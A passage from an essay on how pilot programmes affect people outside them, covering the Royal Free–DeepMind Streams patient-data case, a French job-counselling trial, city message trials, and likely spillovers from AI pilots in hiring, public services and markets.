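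With infectious diseases, some of the benefit appears only once a programme is large. If an illness has a reproduction number of 1.5 and a treatment stops people from passing it on, treating 5% of the population lowers the number to about 1.43, and the illness keeps spreading. Treating 40% lowers it to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. A planner who multiplied the 5% pilot's results by eight would badly underestimate the larger programme's benefit.

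Timing matters as well as size. Employers may need months to create new posts, so an early survey could overstate the lasting displacement. In France, a pilot that ended after eight months would have stopped before participants lost their lead.

### A small test with 1.6 million patients' records

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began working with Google's AI company DeepMind on Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The trust says the app used no AI, only a simple decision tree that the whole health service uses. The case is relevant here because of how the trust tested the app.

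Patients' records began to reach DeepMind's servers in November 2015. In February 2016 DeepMind announced the project without saying how much data it had. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) reports that the data covered every admission, discharge and transfer for more than five years. It included records of people who had never had a test for kidney injury, former patients and people who had died. The trust had not asked or told any of them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) adds that some had only had a blood test processed at one of the trust's laboratories.

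Almost a year after the data transfer began, the app was still a prototype that had been through only small-scale testing, according to *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter from the National Data Guardian, who advises on patient confidentiality. Very few staff used the app, but the pilot used the records of more people than most product launches reach.

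In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the Royal Free NHS trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it gave DeepMind patient records for a test. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) finds that the trust had not adequately informed the roughly 1.6 million patients involved. In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the ICO says it was not persuaded that the test needed so many records. The trust assessed the privacy risks only after DeepMind already had the data.

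The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an outside audit, but did not fine it or stop the project. DeepMind and the trust had already replaced their contract in 2016. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted on DeepMind's behalf that the company had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and not as something that had to be accountable to patients. DeepMind began publishing its contracts and consulting patients.

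The trust had argued that patients consented implicitly because the data was for their direct care. That argument is reasonable when a doctor checks a patient's result on a working app, but much less so during a test, when staff could not yet rely on the app to treat anyone. The outside audit, published in 2018, sided with the trust and judged confidentiality partly by whether a reasonable clinician's conscience would be troubled. The National Data Guardian (2018) rejected this standard, holding that confidentiality depends on what patients expect.

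On the evidence, the patients did not meaningfully take part. They didn't know about the test, so they could not refuse, as Inside Privacy notes in its summary of the ruling. Many could not have benefited either. The trust estimated that kidney injury affects about one in six in-patients, so 12,000 in-patient records would have contained around 2,000 cases. Even if a safety test has to show that the app works for any patient, as the trust might have argued, that would justify testing it on a live feed shortly before launch, not handing over five years of records at the start.

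Nobody found that DeepMind had misused or lost the records, and most patients probably suffered nothing they would have noticed, which made compensation difficult. One patient, Andrew Prismall, sued on behalf of all 1.6 million. Everyone represented in such a claim must have a viable case, so the court considered the weakest possible one, a patient with a single visit for nothing sensitive. That case failed, so the whole claim did, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024. Mourby (2025), in *Private by default*, argues that courts should presume that patients' records are private whenever someone uses them for anything other than care. Without such a rule, organizations running a pilot can slightly affect many people without owing any of them compensation.

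### Whether poor results end a pilot

The Royal Free kept using Streams after the ICO's ruling in July 2017. It had introduced the app on the wards that January, and nurses said it saved them up to two hours a day. In July 2019 the ICO said it had no outstanding concerns, and in 2021 Google announced that it would retire the app. Keeping Streams was defensible, because the ICO had objected to the way the trust tested the app, not to the app itself. Still, by the time of the ruling, withdrawing it would have taken a useful tool away from staff.

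In July 2008, a month before the trial's first follow-up survey began, the French ministry invited bids for a separate and more profitable job-counselling programme. The agencies focused on the new contracts and began enrolling graduates from the comparison group, so Crépon and colleagues had to leave the last groups of participants out of their analysis.

Two cases cannot show how often this happens. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in which American city departments had tested changes to letters and other messages to residents. The departments adopted the tested version after only 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption depended most on whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent or had created a new one.

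Most of these pilots lapsed, so public pilots do not always become permanent, but poor results were not the main reason they lapsed. An AI tool built into a permit office's normal procedure would probably last longer than a stand-alone one, regardless of which worked better. A pilot with a large contract and its own staff may be harder to end than a reworded letter, which costs little and has few defenders.

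### Hiring, public services and markets

None of these trials measured the effects of AI, so any conclusion about AI pilots is an inference. Displacement is most plausible in hiring. If an AI assistant helps 100 applicants write better letters while the number of vacancies stays the same, many of the extra jobs they get will be ones that other applicants would have got, especially in a recession. A tool that only saves recruiters time need not displace any applicant.

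Hiring software could also have an effect that appears only when many employers use the same model, so a pilot at one employer could not reveal it. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of rejecting a certain well-qualified applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 1,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same decision each time, the chance is 50%. Unlike the setback in France, this effect might not fade within a year.

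In public services, the effect on outsiders depends partly on how the office runs its queue. Suppose a permit office spends five hours on each of 1,000 applications, and a tool like Toronto's saves one hour on each of the 200 that use it, cutting the total workload by 4%. With a single queue, everyone waits a little less, and comparing users with non-users would miss this benefit, as in Kenya. If users get priority instead, as some reviewers in Seattle suggested, the others may wait longer.

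The Royal Free's mistake of testing software on real records is the easiest to repeat, because any office can do the same with records it already holds. An office can avoid this mistake by using invented records.

Most office software has no obvious counterpart to the threshold effect in infections. The closest is probably security. If a pilot's AI system finds a flaw in a widely used program and the program's maker releases a fix, the fix also protects people with no connection to the pilot.

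Side effects in markets are harder to predict. One shop's purchasing agent buys too little to move prices, but thousands of agents bidding for the same limited stock could raise them for everyone. Where supply can expand, outsiders may lose little. Crépon and colleagues cite an experiment that gave some workers in an online labour marketplace short jobs and found little sign of harm to the others.
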